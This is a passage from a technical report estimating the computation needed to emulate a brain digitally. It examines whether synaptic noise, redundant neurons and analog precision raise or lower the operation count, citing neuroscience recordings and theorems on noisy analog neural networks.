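No practical bit width would let a program follow one brain's exact activity for long, because chaos amplifies rounding errors as it does other small disturbances. In the simulation by Nolte and colleagues, shifting most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds was eventually enough to change the whole pattern of activity. If, for illustration, an error doubles every 20 milliseconds, each extra bit halves the initial error and so delays the divergence by 20 milliseconds. Going from 8 bits to 32 then delays it by less than half a second. The brain could not repeat its own exact activity either, so a program only has to produce the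 right statistics and the right responses to input.

### Noise as a way to save energy

Random release may persist because making synapses reliable uses energy and brings little benefit. In the earlier example, a neuron's spikes carried at most 6.2 bits per second, and each unreliable synapse passed on 1.4 bits per second. A neuron with 3,000 such independent synapses receives up to 4,200 bits per second. More reliable synapses would deliver more information, but the neuron could pass on almost none of it.

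Levy and Baxter argued in 2002 that synaptic failures can save energy. As *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* (Stone, 2026) summarizes the argument, releasing vesicles randomly with a low probability can increase efficiency because it conserves vesicles. Stone also reanalyzed experiments in which Harris and colleagues changed the strength of synapses that relay visual signals. Stronger synapses conveyed more information per second, but information per joule peaked at the natural strength. It was 62% of the peak at half that strength and 73% at three times that strength.

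Stone derived a formula that accounts for about 77% of the variation in these efficiencies without fitting any parameters to them. The formula assumes the peak lies at the natural strength, so the agreement is evidence only for the shape of the curve on either side of the peak.

Experiments on underfed mice provide more direct evidence that the brain gives up precision to save energy. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted the diet of male mice for two to three weeks, until they weighed 15% less. Excitatory currents in the visual cortex and the estimated energy needed to reverse them both fell by 29%. The neurons compensated by moving their resting voltage closer to threshold and responding more strongly to a given current, so they fired as often as before. But these changes made their voltage responses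 more variable. The neurons became less selective, responding to a 32% wider range of line orientations, and the mice had more trouble making fine visual distinctions. Giving the mice leptin, a hormone that fat cells produce, restored the precision.

However, the savings came from weaker receptors on the receiving neuron, and the researchers found no change in transmitter release. The experiment supports a trade between energy and precision but doesn't show that release failures are part of it. A follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, found that the effect depends on sex.

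*Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity* (Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton, 2026) examined release itself, using five published sets of recordings from before and after synapses changed in strength. In its model, a synapse uses energy to pump out calcium and to replace vesicles. The energy for pumping rises with the release probability, and the energy for replacement rises with the number of vesicles. For each average strength, the model gives the minimum energy needed for a given precision, and the recorded synapses clustered near this minimum. The model also predicted how variable a synapse would be after a change in strength, when tested against variances that the researchers had held back.

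However, Malkin and colleagues inferred the energy from the average and variance of each synapse's responses rather than measuring it. In their best model, precision, defined as one divided by the variance, rises with the fifth power of the energy budget, so doubling precision takes only 15% more energy. If that is right, most synapses must gain very little from being more reliable.

If this account is right, a digital system can drop the noise, because a computer doesn't have to pump calcium or replace vesicles. In the standard calculation's worked example, adding the average effect each time a spike arrives takes 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. An exact copy of a brain might need different weights or thresholds to make up for the missing noise, but those adjustments wouldn't add any operations once the program was running.

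### Noise as sampling

The brain might also use randomness to handle uncertainty. Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a fever and considers 20 diseases, each of which may be present or absent, giving 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. To calculate the exact probability of influenza, a program with no shortcuts has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that include influenza and divide by the total for all combinations.

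A noisy network can instead settle on one combination at a time, visiting each roughly in proportion to its probability. Each pass draws one sample, such as "influenza and nothing else". If influenza appears in 30 of 100 independent samples, its estimated probability is 30%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

The difference in computation between evaluating combinations and sampling grows quickly with the number of diseases. Under the table's assumptions, evaluating a combination takes one operation per disease, and updating a disease during sampling takes one operation for each of the others, plus about ten to turn the sum into a probability and make a random draw.

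| Diseases | Combinations | Operations for the exact sum | Operations for 100 noisy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 2 × 10⁷ | 6 × 10⁴ |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 4 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁵ |

Successive passes tend to resemble each other, so a real sampler would need more than 100 passes. Programmers can also shorten the exact sum if most of the diseases don't affect one another.

*Neural Dynamics as Sampling* (Buesing, Bill and colleagues, 2011) proved that networks of randomly firing neurons can sample in this way under certain conditions. The method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each new sample starts from the previous one. *Probabilistic Inference in General Graphical Models through Sampling in Stochastic Networks* (Pecevski, Buesing and Maass, 2011) extended the result to problems in which causes compete. For example, influenza and pneumonia can both explain a fever,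 so a test that confirms influenza makes pneumonia less likely. Noise is essential in these models, but they show only that a brain could compute in this way, not that it does.

Some recordings fit the idea that a synapse's variability represents uncertainty about its correct weight. If it does, frequently used synapses should vary less, since they have had more chances to learn, and synapses that vary less should change less during learning. Researchers have found both patterns in the visual cortex.

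But Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024), in *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, produced the same two patterns without requiring the network to represent uncertainty. They trained a small artificial network to recognise handwritten digits and let training set the noise level of every synapse, with a penalty on reliability to represent the energy it requires. Training made the important synapses precise and left the others noisy. The important synapses tended to have busier inputs and smaller learning steps, as the sampling account predicts.

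This is more than a coincidence, because Malkin and colleagues proved that reducing their energy-based cost also improves a guarantee on how well the noise approximates the right uncertainty. A brain that only saves energy may therefore appear to represent uncertainty, but evolution may also have arrived at real sampling by saving energy. The two patterns can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities.

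If the brain samples, a digital system has to imitate the noise, but random numbers that take few operations to generate are good enough. At the earlier figures of 3.75 to 7.25 operations per arrival, simulating random release would take 5.6 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the worked case. In the model by Buesing and colleagues, the neurons themselves fire at random, so a program needs one random draw per neuron at each time step. With 1-millisecond steps and seven operations per draw, that adds 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

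The program doesn't have to simulate the molecules that cause the randomness. *Accurate and Fast Simulation of Channel Noise in Conductance-Based Model Neurons* compares a model that follows the random behaviour of ion channels with a simpler one that adds noise with matching statistics. The two models produced very similar results for the reliability of spike timing.

The enormous sums in the table are necessary only for computing exact probabilities. A brain that samples never computes these sums, so they don't measure its computing power.

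### Noise that helps detection or learning

A little noise can help a neuron detect a signal that is too weak to make it fire on its own, an effect engineers call stochastic resonance. Without noise, a neuron that needs a rise of 15 millivolts to fire never responds to a signal of 14. With 1 millivolt of noise, it fires 16% of the time when the signal is present and practically never when it is absent. Among 100 such neurons with independent noise, about 2 would fire for a signal of 13 millivolts, 16 for 14 and 31 for 14.5, so the signal's strength can be estimated from the number of spikes.

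Too much noise spoils the effect by making false alarms common. With 15 millivolts of noise, the neuron fires 47% of the time when the signal is present and 16% of the time when it is absent.

A program can get the same benefit without random numbers. It could lower the threshold by a millivolt, or give the 100 neurons slightly different thresholds so that stronger signals make more of them fire. Neither change adds operations. Noise's role in detection is therefore no reason to raise the count, although a program that copies the brain's thresholds exactly would need to copy the noise too.

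Noise may be harder to replace during learning. Izhikevich and Edelman's model fell silent within the first few seconds unless its synapses sometimes released transmitter without a spike. The researchers simulated one such random release per synapse per second for 30 minutes of model time, while the synapses learned. The network then stayed active on its own after they switched the releases off.

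At the scale of the worked case, one random release per synapse per second would add up to 3 × 10¹⁴ releases per second, twice the number of spike arrivals. A program could instead make one random draw per neuron every millisecond to add the combined effect of about three releases. That would take 10¹⁴ draws per second, and they would be needed only while the network develops.

Random release can also make a trained network use less energy when each synapse learns its own release probability. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* found this in simulations of digit recognition. Networks with the same fixed release probability at every synapse used more energy than networks without randomness. To get the benefit, programmers would have to store and train a probability for every synapse as well as make the random draws.

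### Experiments that could decide

The most informative experiment would make synapses more reliable without changing their average effect, and then test the animal. The accounts predict different results:

| What the noise does | Effect of removing it on behaviour | Operations per second in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Saves energy | Performance improves or stays the same, and the brain uses more energy | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
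| Draws samples | The animal judges uncertainty less well | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Helps detection | The animal misses more faint signals | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ with adjusted thresholds |
| Helps learning | New skills develop more slowly, while old ones survive | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ after training |

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies above ran this experiment. Malkin and colleagues analyzed existing recordings in 2026, and Ribeiro and colleagues added spikes without changing how reliable the synapses were. The experiment would be difficult because the obvious way to make release more reliable, raising its probability, also strengthens the synapse. An experimenter would have to weaken the receptors just enough to compensate.

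More than one account could also be true. Energy costs might explain why synapses are noisy, while other circuits use the resulting noise. Malkin and colleagues argued in 2024 that the deciding question is whether later stages of processing use or ignore the information about uncertainty that synaptic variability carries. To test this, experimenters would have to change the variability without changing the stimulus and see whether the animal's confidence in its choice changed. Recording more variable responses to an ambiguous stimulus would not be enough, since the extra variability might accompany the ambiguity without being used.

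## Averaging across noisy neurons

A program that simulates every neuron may be computing the same signal many times. If 100 neurons fire in proportion to the brightness of one patch of a scene, each with its own random errors, their average is much more accurate than any one of them. A digital system could store that average as one number with a few extra bits and update it once instead of 100 times. Shadlen and Newsome (1994) argued in *Noise, neural codes and cortical organization* that the timing of individual spikes in the cortex conveys little if any information, and that the cortex probably carries noisy firing rates redundantly.

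### Independent noise and shared noise

If *N* neurons signal the same quantity, each with independent noise of variance σ², their sum has variance Nσ² and their average has variance σ²/N. As with repeated readings of a single signal, averaging adds ½ × log₂ N bits. For 100 neurons the gain is 3.3 bits, so one 7.3-bit number could replace 100 signals of 4 bits each.

Neurons that share inputs also share some of their noise. To measure this noise correlation, experimenters repeat a stimulus and calculate how closely the spike counts of two neurons rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2016), in *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information*, put the usual averages between 0.01 and 0.2. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the shared noise adds N(N − 1)ρσ² to the variance of the sum. The average is then only as accurate as the average of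 a smaller number of independent neurons:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With N = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number of neurons is 100/10.9, or about 9. The gain from averaging falls from 3.3 bits to 1.6. Adding more neurons hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why trained observers are often no better at detecting small changes than a single neuron. They recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously in a motion-sensitive area of the monkey cortex and found an average correlation of 0.12. At that correlation, a pool of any size is worth at most eight independent neurons by the formula.

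### Why tuning changes the answer

The formula applies to a plain average of neurons that all respond to the stimulus in the same way. In most groups, the neurons differ in their tuning, meaning how a neuron's average response depends on the stimulus. Suppose that 50 neurons fire more as a line rotates clockwise and 50 fire less, with ρ = 0.1 between every pair as before. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels the noise that all 100 share and adds their signals. The effective number becomes N/(1 − ρ), or 111, instead of 9, so the correlation makes the 100 neurons slightly more accurate than they would be if they were independent.

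As Kohn and colleagues explain, Moreno-Bote and colleagues worked out in 2014 which correlations limit the information a large population can carry. These information-limiting, or differential, correlations are shared fluctuations that change the activity of all the neurons in exactly the way a small change in the stimulus would. If noise in the eye makes a line at 45° produce the responses that normally go with 45.5°, no method of combining the responses of cortical neurons can detect the error.

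Such noise can be very hard to detect in pairs of neurons. Suppose each neuron indicates the angle with an independent error of 10°, and all the neurons share an additional error of 0.5°. The best estimate from N neurons has an error of √(10²/N + 0.5²), which is 1.1° for 100 neurons and 0.51° for 10,000, and never falls below 0.5°. But the shared error produces a correlation of only 0.0025 between two similarly tuned neurons, far below the values that experimenters usually measure. Researchers can therefore learn little from an average correlation about how much a population can gain from averaging. They have to record many neurons together and see whether the information levels off as they include more of them.

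There is good reason to expect that the total information in a population eventually levels off as neurons are added. The visual cortex has many more neurons than the eye has output cells, and as *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out, the brain can't have more information than it receives. Kohn and colleagues add that a circuit that combines its inputs poorly creates information-limiting correlations in later stages.

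### Recordings from hundreds to tens of thousands of neurons

Most of the large recordings come from the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice and use calcium imaging, in which a microscope tracks a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. The usual measure of precision is Fisher information, which equals one divided by the variance of the best estimate of the stimulus. Quadrupling the Fisher information halves the error, which is a gain of one bit.

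Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, recorded 1,031 to 2,191 cells in each of five awake mice. The mice saw striped patterns tilted 30° to the left or right, with 217 to 332 usable trials of each. When the researchers shuffled the trials separately for each cell, which destroys the correlations, information rose in proportion to the number of cells. In the real data it levelled off above about 1,000 cells and fitted the curve

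effective number = N / (1 + εN)

with ε = 0.0019, which puts the ceiling at 1/ε, or about 530 independent cells. The average noise correlation in the same mice was 0.06, so the uniform formula would put the ceiling at 17.

| Neurons in the pool | Effective number if independent | With a uniform correlation of 0.06 | On the curve fitted to V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 14 | 84 |
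| 1,000 | 1,000 | 16 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 17 | 500 |

The two ceilings differ so much because most of the shared noise was harmless. The largest pattern of shared fluctuation was about ten times as strong as any other, but it was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the two stimuli, so it hardly affected the ability to tell them apart.

In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded fewer cells, 273 to 386 at a time in 16 sessions with four mice, but tested eight directions of motion. Their data also fitted a levelling-off curve better than a straight line. They estimated that it would take tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in mouse V1, to hold 95% of the information about direction. This is closer to Rumyantsev and colleagues' result than it seems, because reaching 95% on a curve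 of this shape takes 19 times as many neurons as reaching half, and 19 × 530 is about 10,000. But Kafashan and colleagues had to extrapolate from a few hundred neurons to a population about a hundred times larger.

Larger recordings have cast doubt on the ceiling. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once. From the activity in V1, they could distinguish line orientations only 0.35° apart, almost 100 times finer than the differences mice can detect in behavioural tests. They concluded that perception is limited by how later parts of the brain use these signals, not by noise in the visual cortex.

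It is hard to tell from behaviour which group is right. Rumyantsev and colleagues calculated a threshold of 2.4° to either side of vertical from a second set of five mice, close to an estimate of 2.3° from tests of visual acuity. But they said the agreement was probably a coincidence, and the behavioural thresholds that Kafashan and colleagues list range from 6.6° to 40°.

Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, 2026) reanalyzed the Stringer group's recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice, with about 1,000 trials per degree of orientation. In the mouse they describe in most detail, information grew roughly as the square root of the number of neurons (N to the power 0.52), with no upper limit. Increasing the number of neurons from 1,000 to 100,000 would multiply the information by 11, compared with 1.5 on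 the curve that levels off.

Moosavi and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier evidence from Rumyantsev and colleagues, who had reduced their data to five dimensions before measuring the information. When Moosavi and colleagues applied the same method to simulated neurons whose information grows without limit, the measured information still levelled off. They add that a curve that levels off can fit a limited range of data well even when there is no ceiling.

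These are strong objections to treating 530 as a fixed ceiling, but the new result is also an extrapolation. It depends on how closely the signal lines up with the larger patterns of noise, which Moosavi and colleagues estimated from subsets of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons. After they corrected for the limited number of trials, their average values imply growth closer to N to the power 0.7. They accept that the information available in the retina sets a limit in a real brain, but it is uncertain whether V1 has enough neurons to come close to that limit.

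*Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) seems to show much more redundancy. In a recording of 8,991 V1 neurons, 63 chosen at random were enough to halve the uncertainty about which of 32 striped patterns a mouse was seeing, and 613 were enough to remove 99% of it. For 32 natural images, the numbers were 71 and 513. But identifying one of 32 items takes only 5 bits, so the information has to level off at 5 bits however much more the neurons could convey. The results therefore show that an easy task needs few neurons, but they don't show how many V1 could do without. The calculation also assumes that the neurons' noise is independent for a given stimulus.

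There is less evidence from primates. In *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, Smith and Parker (2021) recorded from V1 and a later visual area, V4, while monkeys judged depth. Within each area, neurons with similar depth preferences had more strongly correlated noise, which could limit information about depth. None of these studies measured redundancy in human cortex.

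### From pools to operations

If a program replaces each pool of *M* neurons with a single unit, the number of neurons falls by a factor of *M*. If every neuron in one pool has a synapse onto every neuron in another, a single connection replaces the *M*² synapses between them, or 10,000 synapses when *M* = 100.

The number of operations usually falls by a factor much smaller than M². If each neuron fires once every two seconds, as in the standard calculation, the 10,000 synapses receive 5,000 spike arrivals a second, each requiring one addition. The merged unit has to fire more often than that because it carries the information that 100 neurons carried together. It could send the pool's 50 spikes each second, or it could instead send a graded value at regular intervals. Each graded value takes one multiply-accumulate, or two FLOPs.

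| Signal from the merged unit | FLOP/s with separate neurons | FLOP/s with merged pools | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the pool's spikes | 5,000 | 50 | 100 times |
| A graded value every 10 ms | 5,000 | 200 | 25 times |
| A graded value every 1 ms | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2.5 times |
| A graded value every 1 ms, with separate synapses also updated every 1 ms | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 times |

Only the last row, which uses clock-driven counting throughout, comes close to M². With event-driven counting, merging can increase the total. For example, two pools of ten neurons need 50 additions a second between them, whereas a merged unit that sends a graded value every millisecond needs 2,000 FLOPs.

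The reduction is also smaller if the pools are not fully connected. When the merged unit sends all the pool's spikes, each spike takes one addition instead of one for every neuron it used to reach in the receiving pool. Merging therefore cuts additions tenfold if each axon contacts ten of the 100 neurons in that pool, and saves none if each axon contacts only one.

A program could instead leave out nine neurons in ten and make the remaining connections stronger. This cuts the number of synapses by a factor of 100, and the number of additions by the same factor, because the remaining neurons fire as often as before. But each neuron then has 300 inputs instead of 3,000, and on the curve fitted to V1, its effective number of inputs falls from about 450 to 190, a loss of 0.6 bits. An area may have far more neurons than it needs to represent a stimulus, but each receiving neuron gets input from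 only a small sample of them and still gains from more inputs.

### When neurons only look redundant

Merging assumes that the neurons in a pool carry the same quantity in every task, and that their targets treat them alike. Kafashan and colleagues tested part of this by picking the cells that best distinguished motion at 0° from motion at 45°. About 30% of the recorded cells held 90% of the information for that task, but the same cells held only about 55% of the information for distinguishing 45° from 90°. When they instead chose cells for their average performance across all directions, they needed about as many as when they picked cells at random.

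A neuron that does not respond to the stimulus can still be useful if it shares noise with one that does, because subtracting part of its activity removes some of that noise. About a third of the cells that Kafashan and colleagues recorded had no clear preference for any orientation or direction, and the team kept these cells in the analysis for this reason.

The brain may also have redundant neurons for reasons that don't apply to a computer, such as speed. *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* (Sriram, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that mice needed less than 100 milliseconds of a visual stimulus to reach their best performance at judging orientation, although single neurons responded sparsely and unreliably to faint stimuli. A neuron that fires at random ten times a second produces an average of one spike in 100 milliseconds, with a standard deviation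 of one. A hundred such neurons, firing independently, produce an average of 100 spikes with a standard deviation of 10, an error of 10%. A single neuron would need ten seconds to reach the same error.

Shared noise reduces the benefit of averaging. With a correlation of 0.1 between neurons, the error of the 100-neuron average is 33%. *Limits to the temporal fidelity of cortical spike rate signals* (Mazurek and Shadlen, 2002) found in simulations that even weak correlation limits how well a group's average rate can follow a changing signal. A digital unit that stores a graded value doesn't have to wait for spikes to accumulate, so it can respond quickly without the extra neurons.

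Redundant firing may also help signals reach the next neurons. *Theory of enhanced-by-coincidence neural information transmission* (2025) argues that correlated neurons can transmit more information even when the correlation reduces the amount they encode, because a receiving neuron that sums its inputs over a short time responds better to spikes that arrive together. A program that passes on a number directly doesn't need redundancy for this purpose.

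The brain may also duplicate neurons to protect against cell death. If their noise is independent, losing 10 neurons from a pool of 100 raises the error of the average by only about 5%, whereas losing a single merged unit would remove the signal entirely. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar trade-off, in which a population is most efficient when its responses are uncorrelated and most robust when they are correlated. A computer can protect a stored number with a backup copy, which takes far less work than running 100 neurons. If the brain duplicates neurons only for speed, transmission or safety, or because unreliable cells use less energy, a digital system can leave out the duplicates.

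### How large a discount

Knowing how many separate signals neurons carry would help us decide how many of them could be merged. Researchers often estimate this with the participation ratio, which counts the independent patterns of activity that have comparable strength. *Structure is in the zoom* (Amin, 2026) analyzed eight recordings of mouse V1, each with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 neurons, and found that the neurons' trial-to-trial fluctuations spanned 73 to 173 dimensions. Dividing the number of neurons by the number of dimensions suggests a roughly 100-fold discount.

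The participation ratio underestimates how many units a program needs, because it gives little weight to weak patterns. The 2019 study by Stringer's group found that the variance of the patterns in V1's responses to natural images falls off slowly, with the *n*th pattern having about 1/*n* of the variance of the strongest. A population with 10,000 such patterns has a participation ratio of only 58. The 58 strongest patterns contain less than half of the variance, so a program with one unit for each of them would discard the rest.

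Moosavi and colleagues also cite evidence that the number of reliable dimensions in spontaneous activity keeps growing as recordings expand to about a million neurons, which would leave little room for merging. But dimensionality is hard to extrapolate. Amin got three growth rates from one recording of 11,311 neurons, depending on how he chose the subsets, and found that the growth with random subsets came almost entirely from the sample size.

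Recordings that measure information about a single stimulus suggest a smaller discount. If the curve that levels off is right, about a tenth of the neurons in mouse V1 hold 95% of the information about direction. If information about orientation instead grows as N to the power 0.52, holding 95% takes 91% of the neurons, and the discount almost disappears. Keeping only a tenth would then lose about 70% of the information, but the error would be only 1.8 times larger, a loss of 0.9 bits. A tenfold discount is therefore possible in either case if a loss of about one bit is acceptable, but only for the one feature tested.

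The evidence thus allows dividing the number of neurons by a factor between 1 (no discount) and about 10. In the worked case, merging fully connected pools of ten neurons would reduce the event-driven count for synapses from 1.5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Leaving out nine neurons in ten would reduce it to 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, if the brain's tasks could tolerate the lost precision at every stage. Assuming no discount is safer for a program that must perform many different tasks, because neurons that are redundant in one task may be needed in another.

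## What noise does to the theoretical power of analog networks

Every count so far has used a finite number of bits for each voltage and synaptic weight. If the brain's function depended on their exact values, no finite number of bits would be enough, because an exact value can have infinitely many digits. Theorems from the 1990s show that an ideal analog network can use all those digits, but that a network with noisy neurons can no longer do so.

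### Packing a memory into one number

The networks in these theorems have a fixed number of neurons, each holding a value between 0 and 1. At each step, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the other neurons' values and the input, then changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The network reads a string of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time and then answers yes or no. Computer scientists call the set of strings it answers yes to a language, and they compare machines by the languages each can recognise.

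The languages the network can recognise depend on its weights, as *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) summarizes. With integer weights, each neuron's value is always 0 or 1, so the network is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. It can check whether a string has an even number of 1s, which takes two states, but not whether the string has as many 0s as 1s, because it would have to remember a difference that can grow without limit. The languages that finite automata can recognise are called the regular languages.

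With fractions as weights, the network can do anything a Turing machine can, meaning an idealised digital computer with unlimited memory. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved this by storing the memory in the digits of a neuron's value. They write the value in base 4, using the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1, with the newest symbol first. The symbols 1, 0, 1 then become q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64, and simple arithmetic is enough to use the memory:

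| Operation | Formula | Result for q = 55/64 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the newest symbol | 4q − 2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Remove it (if it is a 1) | 4q − 3 | 7/16, which stores 0, 1 |
| Add a new 0 | q/4 + 1/4 | 119/256, which stores 0, 1, 0, 1 |

Two such numbers can hold the whole memory tape of a Turing machine, one for each side of the machine's current position. About 1,000 neurons are enough to run any computer program.

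Each stored symbol takes two more bits of precision, so a physical neuron would run out almost immediately. Suppose the value has a random error of 0.01, which matches the estimate of 100 distinguishable levels for the membrane potential. Removing a symbol multiplies the error by four, to 0.04 after one removal and 0.16 after two. Values that start with a stored 0 and values that start with a stored 1 can be as little as 0.25 apart, and an error of 0.16 is more than half that gap, so the third symbol is unreliable.

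### A weight that contains the answers

If the weights can be any real numbers, the network can compute more than a Turing machine can. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) showed that a single irrational weight is enough. Its digits describe an infinite list of logic circuits, one for each length of input. The network measures the length of its input, shifts through the digits until it reaches the circuit for that length, and runs it.

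Such a network can recognise the languages in the class P/poly in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A Turing machine could recognise the same languages in polynomial time if it received an "advice" string for each input length. P/poly includes some problems that no computer program can solve, such as a version of the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. With exponential time, the network can recognise every language, because the weight can contain a table with the answer for every possible string.

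These answers must already be in the weight, and the proof doesn't show how a brain could acquire such a weight. Siegelmann and Sontag also think their networks are unlikely to be able to solve NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through many cities, in polynomial time.

They acknowledged that their work might be irrelevant to human cognition, because neurons are often taken to have low precision, but suggested that the limit might be in how precisely observers can measure a neuron. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, presented a "natural model" of neural computing that is more powerful than Turing machines. Hangartner and Cull (2000) point out that this advantage disappears once the weights have physically realistic limits.

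### How many digits a run can use

Even without noise, a network can use only finitely many bits in a limited time. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a run of T steps depends on only the first bits of each weight and value, with the number of bits needed proportional to T.

Their proof tracks a rounding error through the network. Each step can multiply the error by at most some constant K, which depends on the number of neurons and the largest weight. The answer stays correct if the final error is below 1/4, so for a run of T steps the initial error must be smaller than roughly 1/K^T. That precision takes about T × log₂ K bits. With K = 4, as in the memory example, 100 steps need about 200 bits and 1,000 steps need about 2,000.

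Siegelmann and Sontag then converted the rounded network into an ordinary logic circuit with on the order of T³ gates. Any run of limited length therefore has a finite digital operation count, even if the weights are exact real numbers. A digital computer still lacks a single finite program that works for inputs of every length, but a brain doesn't need one because its lifetime is finite.

But this bound is useless as an estimate for the brain. Eighty years contain about 2.5 × 10¹² 1-millisecond steps, so even one bit per step would mean trillions of bits per weight. We need the theorems about noise to justify a fixed number of bits for runs of any length.

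### Why noise leaves a finite number of states

With any amount of analog noise, these networks can compute no more than a finite automaton can. Maass and Orponen proved this in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* for a broad class of systems that includes networks of spiking neurons. The limit holds even if the network has unlimited time and arbitrary real weights.

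The theorem assumes that the system has a fixed number of variables, each within a limited range, and runs in separate time steps. After each step, noise moves the state at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly over the possible new states, apart from a limited number of breaks. The system must answer correctly with some fixed probability above 50%, such as 90%.

The proof works because noise makes nearby states indistinguishable. After a noisy step, the network's state follows a probability distribution. If two strings produce almost the same distribution, the network will accept them with almost the same probability, whatever symbols come next. But a network that is right 90% of the time must accept some strings with a probability of at least 0.9 and others with at most 0.1, so two strings that need different answers must produce clearly different distributions. In a limited space,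 only finitely many smooth distributions can differ that much, and each can serve as one state of a finite automaton.

Noise limits an analog network to finite precision. Two voltages that differ only in the thousandth digit lead to practically the same distribution of possible states, so that digit can't affect the answer. *On Probabilistic Analog Automata* later extended this result to what it calls "any reasonable" probabilistic automata.

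The proof also gives an upper limit on the number of states, based on the number of variables, their range, and the shape of the noise. But this limit doesn't translate into a useful number of bits per neuron, partly because the size of the noise is a poor guide to its effect. Maass and Orponen give the example of noise that changes every value *x* to something very close to −*x*. This moves many values a long way, but it appears to do less harm than noise that scatters values unpredictably over a much smaller distance, because a designer can allow for a predictable change of sign.

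Maass and Orponen also proved a limit on how much a noisy network's weights can encode. They used the VC-dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the network can produce any combination of yes and no answers, with suitable weights. With noise, the VC-dimension is finite even if the weights are real numbers, and for recurrent networks the limit doesn't depend on the running time. The network therefore can't read an endless table of answers from a weight. But they describe their explicit limits as "very large", so these don't give a practical bit width either.

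Every real computer with a fixed amount of memory is a finite automaton, so being one is not much of a restriction in practice. A program that stores 7 bits for each of 10¹¹ neurons has 2 to the power 7 × 10¹¹ possible states. Maass and Orponen also proved that for every regular language there is a network that recognises it without errors, provided the noise never exceeds some small limit.

### Noise that erases the past

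Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has no maximum size. Large errors are rare, but at any step the noise could move the network to a completely different state. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, showed that Gaussian noise reduces the network's power further, so that it can recognize only definite languages. Whether a string belongs to a definite language depends only on its last *r* symbols, where *r* is fixed for that language, apart from a finite number of short strings.

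A network with Gaussian noise can recognise the strings that end with 0, but not the strings that begin with 0. The second task requires it to remember only one bit, but for an unlimited time.

Each noisy step erases some of the network's past. Maass and Sontag showed that a step has the same effect as replacing the network's state, with probability at least *c*, by a random draw that doesn't depend on the previous state or the input. After *r* steps, the earlier state can change the probability of any answer by at most (1 − c)ʳ. If the correct answer depends on the first symbol and the network has to be right 90% of the time, that symbol must change the probability of a yes by at least 0.8. With c = 0.01, a change that large is impossible after 23 steps.

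For a large network, *c* can be so small that the theorem sets no practical limit on memory. Suppose each of 100 neurons has an independent 50% chance of a random replacement at each step. The chance that all are replaced at once is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the formula allows a memory to last for almost 3 × 10²⁹ steps. The actual memory could be much shorter, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

Siegelmann, Roitershtein and Ben-Hur, in *Noisy Neural Networks and Generalizations*, identified the general condition behind this forgetting, called weak ergodicity. It means that after enough steps with the same input, the network's probabilities are almost the same whatever state it started in. The noise can be continuous or come in jumps, and it can depend on the input. The result also covers networks that add neurons as they run.

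They also proved that if a system forgets in this way, a sufficiently small change to its behaviour has only a small effect on its outputs, however long the input is. This strengthens the case for finite precision, because old rounding errors fade along with old inputs. If rounding changes the probabilities by at most *a* at each step, the total change never exceeds *a*/*c*. With c = 0.01, the total is at most 100 times the error from one step, so log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 extra bits are enough for a run of any length. Without noise, the required number of bits kept growing with the number of steps.

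But the same formula gives an implausibly large number of bits for a brain. With 100 neurons and c = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it gives 100 extra bits, and with 10¹¹ neurons it gives 10¹¹. The formula only guarantees that some finite precision is enough in the worst case, so a realistic number of bits has to come from measured noise.

### Random elements in a reliable network

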